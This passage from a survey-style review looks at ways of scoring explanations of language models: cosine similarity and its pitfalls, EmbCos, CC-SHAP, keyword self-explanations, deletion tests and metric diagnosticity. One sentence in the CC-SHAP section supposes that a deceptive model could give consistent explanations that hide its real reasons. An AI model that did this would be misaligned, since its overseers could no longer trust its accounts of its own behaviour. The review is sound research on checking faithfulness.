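Crowding makes cosine scores less accurate as well as higher. Parupudi compared the models' cosines with the correct labels, such as human similarity ratings, in seven datasets of sentence pairs. The average rank correlation was 0.60 for the ten well-spread models and 0.32 for the nine crowded ones. Removing the ten most dominant directions from the crowded models' embeddings raised their average to 0.42, while removing ten random directions changed little. The dominant directions therefore probably cause part of the gap between the two groups.

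Most of the well-spread models had extra training for comparing texts, and most of the crowded ones were plain language models. BERT, which LExT uses, appears to be in the crowded group. Anyone comparing explanations by cosine similarity should therefore at least choose a model built for comparing texts.

The amount of crowding also determines what a given cosine means. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) reports the average cosine between pairs of invoice texts for three ways of writing the input. The averages ranged from 0.28 to 0.50 with SBERT, a model trained to compare sentences, and from 0.93 to 0.97 with DeBERTa, a plain language model. A cosine of 0.8 would therefore mean that two invoices were unusually similar if it came from SBERT, but unusually different if it came from DeBERTa.

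### Topic counts for more than correctness

Even well-spread embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) had language models turn tables of SHAP values into short written explanations of 60 predictions about football awards, credit risk and students' results. They also wrote their own explanation of each prediction and compared the two sets using an embedding model that then topped a public ranking.

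Cosine similarity was fairly good at matching explanations of the same prediction. For 42 of the 60 human-written explanations, the closest of GPT-4o's 60 explanations was the one based on the same table. With BLEURT, a trained score for comparing texts, this was true for 29.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues then gave the models false tables. They reversed the order of importance of the four features in each table and the sign of every effect, so that scoring goals might now reduce a team's chance of an award. The average cosine similarity with the human-written explanations, which had been between 0.92 and 0.93, fell by only 0.002 to 0.011, depending on the model and the run. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3 70B while keeping the correct tables lowered it by about 0.005, so changing the model could affect the score as much as reversing the whole explanation.

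The false explanations were partly right because the models sometimes corrected an absurd effect. Between 15% and 31% of the effects they described had the same direction as in the original table. But the order of importance was almost always wrong, and the cosine hardly changed. The cosine had succeeded at matching probably because different predictions depend on different features, and explanations that name the same features get similar embeddings even when they describe those features differently.

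A plain keyword list doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the answer, so cosine similarity's insensitivity to that difference matters less for keywords than for full explanations. Negation is a problem for both, because "not" may itself be a keyword. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated its similarity in meaning to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96 out of 1. With one embedding model, the cosine between these two sentences was 0.82, while the cosine between the first sentence and its negation was 0.94. Eight of nine models gave the negation a higher cosine than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same cosine.

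Cao repeated the comparison on a standard dataset of sentence pairs. For pairs that people had judged very different, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to the second sentence in 99% of cases. This was still true for about 23% of the pairs that people had judged nearly equivalent.

The embeddings contain information about negation, but it has little influence on the cosine. Cao gave more weight to the coordinates that best separated paraphrases from negations. Learning these weights from 1,000 examples raised average accuracy from 59% to 75% on a harder test, in which the model had to find the paraphrase among three candidates. The gain was only about two points when the weights came from a different dataset, so a user would need examples from their own task.

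A word's frequency also affects its score. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) compared pairs of uses in which a word had the same meaning, and found that the cosine fell by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubled. A word 1,000 times as common as another would therefore score about 0.1 lower for an equally good match. A list of everyday words such as "bad" could thus score lower than an equally good list of rare ones.

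### When training leaves the scale open

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) reports a more basic problem. In some models, the cosine similarity between two embeddings depends on a choice of scale that has no effect on the model's predictions.

They studied simple recommender systems. Such a system might give every user and every film a vector, and predict a user's interest in a film from the dot product of the two. In an invented example, if someone multiplies the first coordinate of every film by 3 and divides the first coordinate of every user by 3, all the predictions stay the same, but the cosine between two films changes.

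| Vectors of two films | Vector of a user | Predicted interest in each film | Cosine between the films |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 4) | 6 and −2 | 0 |
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (2/3, 4) | 6 and −2 | 0.8 |
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (2, 4/3) | 6 and −2 | −0.8 |

The penalty that developers add to keep the numbers small determines whether training settles on a single scale. Steck and colleagues proved that with one common penalty, applied to the product of the two sets of vectors, every rescaling is equally good. In a special case, one of the permitted scales gives every pair of different films a cosine of exactly 0. With another common penalty, applied to each set separately, the cosines are unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity.

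The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where each layer may have its own penalty, but they did not test this.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine. If training keeps every vector at length 1, as it does for models built to compare sentences, rescaling is impossible because it would change the lengths. Setting the lengths to 1 after training does not help, because the choice of scale has already affected the directions.

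The proof has a gap, because rescaling can change the cosine between two films even when both keep length 1. At that length, the two films in the first row of the table are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Rescaling can turn them into (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. Adding a third film at (1, 0) would rule this out, and a real system has thousands of varied items, so Bouhsine's conclusion probably holds in practice. It does not cover plain BERT, whose training did not fix the lengths, so it cannot be used to defend LExT's cosines, though nobody has shown that they are arbitrary.

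### Comparing the keywords with one another

An expert's explanation is not always available. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a score called EmbCos, which measures how similar the words in a list are to each other.

Their lists explain a concept inside the model, meaning a pattern in its internal activity, such as the activity of one artificial neuron. Each list shows which words go with that pattern across many texts. It doesn't explain a single output, such as why the model labelled a particular comment as offensive.

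Li and colleagues make two lists for each concept. For the input list, they run many texts through the model, find the words at which the concept is most active, and add the nearby words whose removal affects that activity most. For the output list, they set the model's internal state to the concept and record which words the model is then most likely to write. EmbCos is the average cosine over all pairs of words in a list of n words:

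EmbCos = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(word i, word j), for all pairs with i < j

If the three pairs in a three-word list have cosines of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.5. The input list for one high-scoring concept included "north", "west", "east" and "South". The list for a low-scoring concept included "task", "carbohydrates", "radiation" and "musician".

EmbCos measures whether a list of keywords is coherent, not whether it is correct. A user could apply it to a keyword explanation of a single output, but the results would often be misleading. For "They are repulsive human beings", the unhelpful list "human, beings" would probably score well, while the correct list, "repulsive", would have no score because EmbCos compares pairs of words. "God, belief, church" would also score well as an explanation of the newsgroup classifier, even though that classifier relied on message headers.

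High values are also less impressive than they look, because the average cosine can itself be high. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) reports averages between words and word fragments in the vocabularies of several embedding models, including 0.76 for gte-base and 0.73 for SFR-Embedding-2_R. The cosines varied much less in gte-base, so a pair with a cosine of 0.85 would be 3.3 standard deviations above the average there, but only 1.9 above it in SFR-Embedding-2_R.

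### How repeatable EmbCos is

Li and colleagues tested EmbCos and competing measures on 200 concepts from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Half were single neurons, and the other half came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, few of which are active at once.

To check repeatability, the researchers scored every concept twice and required a test-retest correlation of at least 0.9 between the two sets of results. EmbCos is a formula with no random step, so it was certain to pass. A score based on GPT-4 failed because GPT-4's answers vary from run to run. In that method, GPT-4 describes a concept from a few examples, then uses the description to predict how active the concept will be at each word. The score depends on how accurate the predictions are.

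Cronbach's alpha is a harder test for EmbCos because it shows whether different texts lead to the same ranking of concepts. The researchers scored the concepts on J separate batches of text and compared how much the scores vary within each batch with how much their totals vary:

α = J/(J − 1) × (1 − sum of the batch variances / variance of the totals)

Suppose two batches both score three concepts 1, 2 and 3. Each batch has a variance of 2/3, and the totals 2, 4 and 6 have a variance of 8/3, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1. If the second batch gives 2, 1 and 3 instead, the totals are 3, 3 and 6, their variance is 2, and alpha falls to 0.67.

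EmbCos again passed the minimum of 0.9. However, alpha rises with the number of batches, and Li and colleagues used ten, with 256 passages in each. If the batches have equal variance, an alpha of 0.9 requires an average correlation of only about 0.47 between batches. A user who scored concepts on a single batch might therefore get a much less stable ranking.

Three other scores failed on alpha. Two of them, UCI and UMass, also measure coherence, but they count how often words occur together instead of comparing embeddings. This works badly for words that can replace each other. A text that contains "north" may not contain "east", so a concept for compass directions ranked 172nd of 200 on UCI but first on EmbCos. The third, GRAD-Loss, measures faithfulness, so it is not an alternative to EmbCos. Li and colleagues judged these three scores and the GPT-4 score too unreliable.

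### Agreement with human raters

Three people from the researchers' own institution rated the input and output words of all 200 concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced each concept. Kendall's rank correlation between any two raters was between 0.72 and 0.81. This is the share of pairs of items that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

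The table compares the ratings of the input words with EmbCos and with the GPT-4 score.

| Score | Kendall | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbCos on the input words | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 score | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

With 200 concepts, the gaps between EmbCos and the GPT-4 score on all three correlations with human ratings are small enough to be due to chance. The GPT-4 score is ahead on one of the three, although Li and colleagues write that EmbCos agrees better with people. The real advantage of EmbCos is that it is cheaper, since the GPT-4 score cost about a dollar per concept. On output words, EmbCos had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the ratings, while the GPT-4 score, which reflects only when a concept is active in the input, had 0.12.

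On the input words, the raters' scores agreed more closely with each other (0.74 to 0.81) than with EmbCos (0.56). EmbCos is therefore a poorer guide to one person's ratings than another person's ratings would be.

The instructions to the raters also favoured EmbCos. Raters were asked to consider whether the words shared a topic, a grammatical role or a form, such as all being endings for the same word, which is close to a definition of coherence. The study shows that EmbCos measures coherence roughly as people see it, but not that people understand the model better after reading a coherent list or would accept the list as a reason for anything.

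Li and colleagues also measured faithfulness by removing a concept from the model's internal activity, or strengthening it slightly, and recording how the output changed. These faithfulness scores correlated at about 0.5 with one another but only 0.0 to 0.3 with the readability scores, which include EmbCos. Li and colleagues count this in favour of their scores, since measures of different properties should not agree closely. It also means that a high EmbCos score alone is little evidence that the concept affects what the model writes.

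The pattern was similar in other layers of Pythia-70M and in the smallest version of GPT-2. Both models have fewer than 125 million parameters, so the figures may not carry over to large models.

### Using cosine on a new task

The evidence best supports using EmbCos for a modest task, sorting thousands of lists so that people can look at the most promising ones first. Even for that task, the correlation of 0.70 applies to one kind of list, one small model and three raters. A user with a different task should have people rate a random sample of lists and check that EmbCos ranks them similarly. The sample can't be very small, because with 30 lists a measured correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value between about 0.45 and 0.85. With 200 lists, the range narrows to about 0.62 to 0.76.

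A fixed pass mark such as 0.8 is meaningless without a baseline from the same embedding model and the same kind of text. For a score like LExT's, a natural baseline is the cosine between each explanation and the expert's explanation for a different patient. If matched pairs average 0.90 and mismatched pairs 0.87, most of the 0.90 comes from both texts being about medicine. Negated versions of the expert's text are a useful second control, since they show how high an explanation that contradicts the expert can score.

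Baselines also help explain why comparing raw cosines from two embedding models is a mistake. The better model ranks explanations more as people do, and it may well have the lower cosines. Users who need an estimated rating instead of a ranking can use part of the sample to fit a curve from cosines to human ratings. Parupudi compared nineteen similarity formulas and found that fitting such a curve to each one removed about 95% of the differences in their calibration.

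Even with these checks, a high cosine similarity is not evidence of faithfulness. A model that copied the expert's explanation word for word would score 1, even if it had reached its answer without using the patient's notes.

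## Keywords a language model names for its own output

Cosine similarity can be evidence of faithfulness only if at least one of the two vectors describes what the model responded to. Attribution-based scores meet this condition because the tester calculates how much each input word contributed to the answer, builds a matching vector for the explanation, and compares the two. Researchers use these scores on self-explanations, such as the keywords that Llama 3 and Gemma 3 named in the Portuguese study.

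### From an explanation to a vector

Suppose an attribution method gives the words of "They are repulsive human beings" the values 0, 0, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the answer "offensive". The tester gives a 1 to each word the model names and a 0 to the others, then compares these marks with the attributions.

| Words the model names | Marks | Cosine | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "repulsive" | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
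| "human", "beings" | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.17 | −0.27 |

Pearson's correlation is the cosine after subtracting each vector's average from its values. It is negative here because "human" and "beings" have below-average attributions. The cosine can be negative only if some attributions are negative.

An explanation in full sentences has no list to mark. CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) introduced in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, instead calculates SHAP values for every word the model writes. It first turns the values φ for each written word into shares:

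share of input word j = φⱼ / Σ |φᵢ|

An input word that counted against the output has a negative share. CC-SHAP averages each input word's shares over all the words of the explanation, then takes the cosine between these averages and the shares for the answer. If the model answers "offensive" and explains this with "insulting people", CC-SHAP averages each input word's shares for "insulting" and "people" and compares these averages with the shares for "offensive".

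| Word the model writes | They | are | repulsive | human | beings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "offensive" (the answer) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "insulting" | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "people" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average for the explanation | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The cosine between the first row and the last is 0.80, on a scale from −1 to 1.

CC-SHAP depends on which input words the model used in writing the explanation, not on what the explanation claims. If the model wrote that "repulsive" had not affected its answer, that sentence would probably depend heavily on "repulsive", so the claim could score well even if it were false. The problem is smaller for keyword lists, which claim only that their words mattered.

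For an input of p tokens (words or word fragments), Parcalabescu and Frank sample 2p + 1 of the 2ᵖ possible combinations. With 20 tokens, that is 41 out of 1,048,576. One example still takes about four minutes. CC-SHAP is fairly repeatable. Its scores varied much less between runs than those of older tests, because the input contributions stayed almost the same even when the model worded its explanation differently. It needs no specially written test inputs, but SHAP masks words, so the doubts about unnatural text still apply.

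### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Ambsdorf (2022) had already proposed a similar score, Attribution-Similarity, in the master's thesis *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, for a system that answers questions about pictures. One network chooses the answer and a second, GPT-2, writes the explanation. The score uses cosine similarity to compare integrated gradients for the answer with those for the explanation, separately for the words and the picture. It rescales each cosine to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means a cosine of 0.

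Ambsdorf argues that if the second network reliably explains the first, both must respond to the same inputs. But two networks can respond to the same inputs without one explaining the other. For example, one program might output a number unchanged while another only checks whether the number is zero, and both would depend entirely on the same input. Ambsdorf nevertheless conjectures that if the attributions match across a large set of difficult tasks, the second network does model the first, and on that basis calls the score a measure of faithfulness.

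Parcalabescu and Frank describe their score, CC-SHAP, and the older tests they compared it with as measures of self-consistency, not faithfulness. They regard similar contributions of the input words to the answer and the explanation as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could use the same words for both while processing them quite differently. A deceptive model could also give consistent explanations that hide its reasons.

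Ambsdorf's own experiment supports the more cautious name. The explaining network normally receives the question, the answer and the first network's internal features. Ambsdorf expected the most faithful explanations from a version that received only the features, and the least faithful from one that received only the question and answer. The table gives the scores for the input words. The task in e-SNLI-VE is to decide whether a sentence fits a picture, and the task in VQA-X is to answer questions about pictures.

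| What the explaining network receives | e-SNLI-VE | VQA-X |
|---|---|---|
| Features, question and answer | 0.524 | 0.637 |
| Features only | 0.646 | 0.485 |
| Question and answer only | 0.450 | 0.599 |

The prediction held on e-SNLI-VE but failed on VQA-X, where the network with no access to the first network's processing scored higher than the one that relied on it completely. Ambsdorf suggests that VQA-X has too few examples for its 3,129 possible answers. Another possibility is that the score does not track faithfulness. The score also had no correlation above 0.2 with versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that used the same explanation attributions.

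CC-SHAP values tend to be low. Parcalabescu and Frank tested eleven models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task. When the models explained their e-SNLI answers afterwards, the averages ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than the base versions, but model size made no clear difference.

A low score should count against an explanation if faithfulness requires similar contributions. That requirement is doubtful for full sentences, because a model has to draw on some words just to write a grammatical sentence about the right subject. In the worked example, "people" lowered the score to 0.80 although the explanation contained nothing false. Only a test on a model whose reasons are known in advance could show how much a given score indicates about faithfulness.

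### Agreement with which method?

A score of this kind also depends on which attribution method the tester chooses, because these methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% reported meeting such disagreements in their day-to-day work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes that when two methods conflict, practitioners have little concrete evidence about which to trust, if either. It proposes training models so that the methods agree more, but agreement produced by training would not show that either method is right.

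A match between a keyword list and one method therefore proves little. CC-SHAP partly avoids this problem because it uses SHAP for both the answer and the explanation, but a bias that affects both can raise the score. If an attribution method gave full stops high values whatever the model was writing, the answer and the explanation would look alike for that reason alone. One control would be to have the model write an unrelated sentence about the same text and calculate its score too.

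### Food recalls and film reviews

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) compared the keywords that models named with the results of several attribution methods. They used two sizes of Gemma 1.1 and one Llama 3 model, ranging from 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models sorted the titles of 200 food recalls into six kinds of hazard, such as "biological" or "allergens", and labelled 200 snippets from film reviews as positive or negative. Recall titles usually contain one or two decisive words, such as "salmonella", while the evidence in a review is more spread out.

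After each answer, the researchers asked the model for the phrases that had most influenced it, as many as the human annotators had marked. They converted the phrases to marks and correlated them with the human highlights and with three attribution methods: gradient times input; the last layer's attention weights multiplied by their gradients; and their own "inverted gradient", which estimates what change in the input would produce a given change in the output.

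For the deletion test, they masked the words in steps of 20%, starting with the most important, and recorded how often the answer changed. They then repeated the test starting with the least important words. If the explanation is good, the answer should stay the same for as long as possible in this second test.

| | Food recalls | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Named phrases and human highlights | Correlated | Correlated, but unevenly |
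| Named phrases and gradient times input | Correlated | Not correlated |
| Named phrases and attention times gradient | Correlated for Llama 3 only | Not correlated |
| Named phrases and inverted gradient | No clear correlation | Not correlated |
| Best in the deletion test | Named phrases, human highlights and inverted gradient | Human highlights and counterfactuals (two larger models) |

(A counterfactual here is a version of the text that the model has edited to reverse its own answer.)

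On food recalls, the named phrases would have seemed faithful to a tester who trusted gradient times input and unfaithful to one who trusted the inverted gradient. Yet the named phrases and the inverted gradient were both among the best in the deletion test, though they had no clear correlation with each other. On film reviews, the named phrases resembled the human highlights but did no better than the gradient methods when masked. Randl and colleagues found no clear connection between the correlations and the deletion results.

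Randl and colleagues suspect that the models name whatever a person would probably name. In a recall notice about salmonella, the annotator marks "salmonella", the gradient is probably large for that word, and the model names it, so all three agree even if the model has no insight into its own processing. This explanation fits the loss of agreement with the gradients on film reviews. A direct check would use the model's mistakes, because the words behind a wrong answer are less likely to be the ones a person would mark. The models should have made plenty of mistakes on the recall task, where none had an F1 above 0.36, but Randl and colleagues do not report them separately.

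The deletion test also treats the two kinds of explanation differently. An attribution ranks every word, but a list of phrases doesn't rank the words outside it, so the researchers masked those in random order. Once the named phrases are gone, the test measures the effect of random masking. When the test masks words in the reverse order, attribution methods may do worse than phrase lists because they often give high values to punctuation, which helps a model process a sentence but carries little information about salmonella.

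### Are named words closer to human highlights?

In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) also found that the words models named resembled those people highlighted. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Mixtral on sentences from film reviews and on news articles about forced labour, and asked for keywords only when the model had answered correctly. Without a word limit, the models named about 80% of the words in the film sentences, while people had marked about 30%, so Brandl and Eberle set an upper limit based on the human count.

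They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model and a person each mark 30% of the words, they will agree on 58% of the words by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If they actually agreed on 82%, kappa would be (0.82 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.57.

On English film sentences, kappa between the words a model named and the words humans highlighted was 0.53 to 0.60 for three of the models and 0.32 to 0.35 for Mixtral. On the forced labour articles, it ranged from 0.06 for "abuse of vulnerability" to 0.44 for "physical and sexual violence", whose keywords are easier to spot. Attributions from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network, mostly had a kappa near 0 with the human highlights. One likely reason is that the tokens with the highest attributions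 were often in the instructions, which do affect the answer but which annotators could not highlight.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. They used e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios, a set of short biographies in which people marked the words that reveal a medical profession. The table gives the overlap with human highlights as F1 in per cent. Its first two rows give the range across three open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

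| Source of keywords | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 40–46 | 21–29 | 44–60 |
| Best of three attribution methods | 35–46 | 32–38 | 38–46 |
| Named by GPT-4 Turbo | 53 | 43 | 61 |
| Random words | 27 | 34 | 22 |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attributions are closer to human highlights than the words a model names in most cases. An attribution method came first in five of the nine combinations of open model and dataset, and in seven of nine after they trained the models further on each task. But they compared three attribution methods with only one prompt, which gave attributions more chances to come first. On FEVER, the attributions came first with scores close to those of random words, while the words the open models named scored below chance. On MedicalBios, which the models handled well before the further training, the named words were closer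 to the human highlights for all three models.

The questions in the two studies also differed. Fayyaz and colleagues asked the models to justify the correct label even when they had chosen another, and the open models' accuracy on e-SNLI was close to chance. Together, the studies suggest that named words resemble human highlights when the model can do the task, but they do not support the claim that named words are always closer to those highlights than attributions are.

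The faithfulness results conflict too. Brandl and Eberle masked the words named by the model, those picked by attribution methods and those highlighted by humans. Probability fell by a similar amount for all three, and their ranking depended on the task and model. Fayyaz and colleagues found attributions more faithful, but only after retraining the models, because the deletion test had hardly worked before that.

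### When the answer survives without the text

Fayyaz and colleagues masked every word of the input and checked whether the model's answer changed. For Mistral and Llama 2 on e-SNLI, the answer never changed. On FEVER, it changed in fewer than 2% of cases for all three open models. Llama 2 and Llama 3 had answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the e-SNLI examples, whatever the sentences contained.

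If the answer stays the same when the whole text is gone, a deletion test has little chance of telling a good list from a bad one. The problem has at least three causes, and they call for different conclusions:

- The model may ignore the text and always give the same answer. Then no keyword list is faithful, and a score near zero is correct.
- The model may use the text but fall back on the same answer without it. In the study by Randl and colleagues, the smaller Gemma labelled every fully masked recall "biological". About 30% of the recalls had that label to begin with, so no explanation could change the answer for more than 70% of them.
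- The model may recognise the text from a few remaining words and recall the answer from training.

Probabilities help with the second cause. Suppose masking "salmonella" lowers the probability of "biological" from 0.95 to 0.40, which is still the highest of the six classes. The label stays the same, so the word scores 0 on a test that counts changed labels but 0.55 on comprehensiveness.

Other tests of self-explanations fail in the same situation. Parcalabescu and Frank ran several on GPT-2, whose answers hardly ever changed when the input did. GPT-2 was rated 98% to 100% faithful on tests that count an unchanged answer as a good sign, such as rewording part of the model's reasoning, but 0% or 1% on tests that count it as a bad sign, such as cutting the reasoning short. These scores reflect the design of each test and provide almost no information about GPT-2's explanations.

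As a remedy, Fayyaz and colleagues trained the open models further on the task. The table shows the percentage of e-SNLI examples for which the label changed when they masked different words.

| Words masked | Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words, before further training | 0 | 0 | 79 |
| All words, after it | 69 | 57 | 81 |
| Human highlights, after it | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| Gradient times input, after it | 41 | 46 | 46 |
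| Words the model named, after it | 16 | 33 | 22 |
| Random words, after it | 27 | 27 | 28 |

After the training, gradient times input beat named words for every model on all three datasets. The margins were small on FEVER and MedicalBios, about 3 to 8 points, but large on e-SNLI, where the named words did worse than random ones for two models.

That comparison is unfair to self-explanations for two reasons. First, the models sometimes named too few words or words that were not in the text, so the test masked fewer words for them. Second, the extra training was for classification, not for explaining, and seems to have made the explanations worse. Llama 3's overlap with human highlights on e-SNLI fell from 43% to 30%, close to the 27% for random words. The result is good evidence against the keywords these retrained models named, but weaker evidence about the models people talk to.

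Before comparing keyword lists, a tester can mask the whole text and report how often the model's answer changes. If the answer changes 80% of the time, a list whose masking changes it 45% of the time has more than half the effect of masking everything. The deletion test is unsuitable for a model and task where masking the whole text changes the answer only 2% of the time.

### Larger models and counterfactual explanations

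All of these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, most of them small. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) covers a wider range of sizes, though its ten models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, also date from 2024. Each model had to classify film reviews and e-SNLI pairs, then edit each text as little as possible so that its own answer would change. It then classified the edited text. Because the model replaces evidence instead of removing it, this test can work even when masking would leave the answer unchanged.

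| Task | Family | Answers changed, smallest model | Answers changed, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion parameters) | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 (1.5 to 72 billion) | 12% | 87% |
| e-SNLI | Llama 3 | 20% | 89% |
| e-SNLI | Qwen 2.5 | 51% | 94% |

Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Larger models also made more of their edits inside the human highlights. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at identifying the evidence behind their own decisions.

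Skill at editing could explain much of the same trend. Some of the failures Randl and colleagues saw had little to do with self-knowledge. When asked to change a recall about salmonella, the Gemma models put "salmonella" in bold type, and Llama 3 replaced it with "E. coli", which is also a biological hazard. A large model avoids such mistakes because it understands the task. It can change its own answer by replacing "dull" with "engaging", but that edit would probably change any competent classifier's answer. Giving the edited texts to a different model would be a useful control. If they changed that model's answers just as often, the edits would show knowledge of film reviews and not of the model itself.

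One of the three prompts asked the model to list the words that had caused its answer, and then to edit only those. Kalyvas and colleagues report that this made the explanations more human-like but less faithful. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. This prompt had the highest share of edits inside human highlights in 15 of 20 settings. But answers changed 63% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the plain prompt and 65% for a prompt that kept the original conversation in context.

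The trade-off does appear in the three largest Qwen models. Compared with the plain prompt, listing keywords first raised the share of edits inside human highlights from 46% to 53% and lowered the share of changed answers from 90% to 84%. In the largest Llama model, it did not lower the share of changed answers on either task. So a prompt can make keywords more plausible to people but less faithful to the model, though it does not always do so.

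An 84% success rate for large models' keywords is fairly encouraging, since editing only the named words usually reversed the answer. It does not prove that those words caused the original answer, because changing "film" to "disaster" might reverse a positive label even if "film" had contributed nothing to it.

### Do language models defeat deletion tests?

Herrewijnen and colleagues object to deletion tests for language models because of randomness, sensitivity to small changes in the prompt, and background knowledge. Their July 2026 opinion paper reports no experiments, but we can judge how serious each problem is from the studies above.

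Randomness is the easiest problem to deal with. Both Fayyaz and colleagues and Kalyvas and colleagues turned off random sampling, so the model always picked its most probable next word. Where that is impossible, as with some commercial models, a tester can run the unchanged text several times. If the answer changes in 10% of those reruns, a change in 12% of the runs after a deletion shows almost nothing, but randomness cannot explain a change in 50%.

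Sensitivity to the prompt is harder to account for, because deleting any word may affect the model's output. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend measuring this sensitivity separately, and random deletions are one way to do so. On e-SNLI, masking random words changed Mistral's answer 27% of the time, while masking the words chosen by gradient times input changed it 41% of the time. The 41% therefore overstates how much the choice of words contributed, but the 14-point difference is still evidence that gradient times input found words that mattered.

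Background knowledge is the most serious problem, but mainly when an answer survives a deletion, because the model may have known the answer without the deleted words. If the answer changes far more often than it does after random deletions of the same length, background knowledge is a poor explanation, since it would tend to keep the answer the same. It is therefore a strong objection to calling a list unfaithful because of a low score, but a weak objection to preferring one list to another on the same model when masking the whole text usually changes the answer.

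Herrewijnen and colleagues extend their criticism to counterfactuals, because a model may respond to hidden patterns in text that it wrote itself. Kalyvas and colleagues' test is open to this criticism because the same model writes and classifies the edited text. Having a person or another model make equally small edits to the named words would avoid this problem. It would also test the model's choice of keywords separately from its skill at rewriting them.

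## Testing the scores where the right answer is known

Randl and colleagues could not tell whether gradient times input or the inverted gradient was the better guide to their models' keywords. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic noted in 2026 that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation directly. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on the reasoning that language models write out, defines true faithfulness as a yes-or-no fact about whether the computation an explanation describes produced the answer. According to the paper, testers can only approximate this fact, through expert audits or by constructing cases.

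A tester can construct cases where the reason for the model's prediction is known in advance. The easiest way is to make explanations that are almost certainly bad, such as random numbers. It takes more work to plant a reason in the training data or change a fact that the model relies on. If a score or an attribution method fails on such cases, it is hard to defend using it on real ones.

### Real attributions against random numbers

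Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, started from a conflict between two scores. They used four attribution methods to explain how a small network classified the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". On sufficiency, LIME ranked last and word omission, which deletes each word in turn and records the fall in probability, ranked first. These two swapped places on another score, the share of words one has to delete before the label changes.

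To decide which scores to trust, they defined diagnosticity. For a score F and two explanations u and v of the same output:

D(F) = P(F rates u above v | u is more faithful than v)

Estimating this requires pairs in which u is known to be more faithful, but people disagree about which explanations are more faithful. Chan and colleagues instead used pairs in which u is very likely to be more faithful. They took u from an attribution method and made v by giving every word a random number between 0 and 1. They also proved that if u is more faithful with a probability above 1 − ε, the estimate is off by less than ε. So if the attributions are more faithful in more than 95% of pairs, the error is under five percentage points.

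They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and network. The datasets were SST and IMDB film reviews and AG News articles, and the networks were BERT and a simpler convolutional network (CNN). The attributions came from LIME, word omission, plain gradients and integrated gradients. The table shows average diagnosticity and the average number of model runs needed to score one explanation.

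| Score | What it checks | BERT | CNN | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in probability without the top words | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Fall in probability with only the top words | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Whether the probability rises as words return, least important first | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation | Whether deleting more important words lowers the probability more | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
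| Fraction of tokens | Share of words to delete before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Most informative token | Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The argument for them depends more on how little computation they need than on their accuracy. Sufficiency and monotonicity are too close in accuracy to rank on either network, but monotonicity needs one run for every word, or 193 runs for an average IMDB review.

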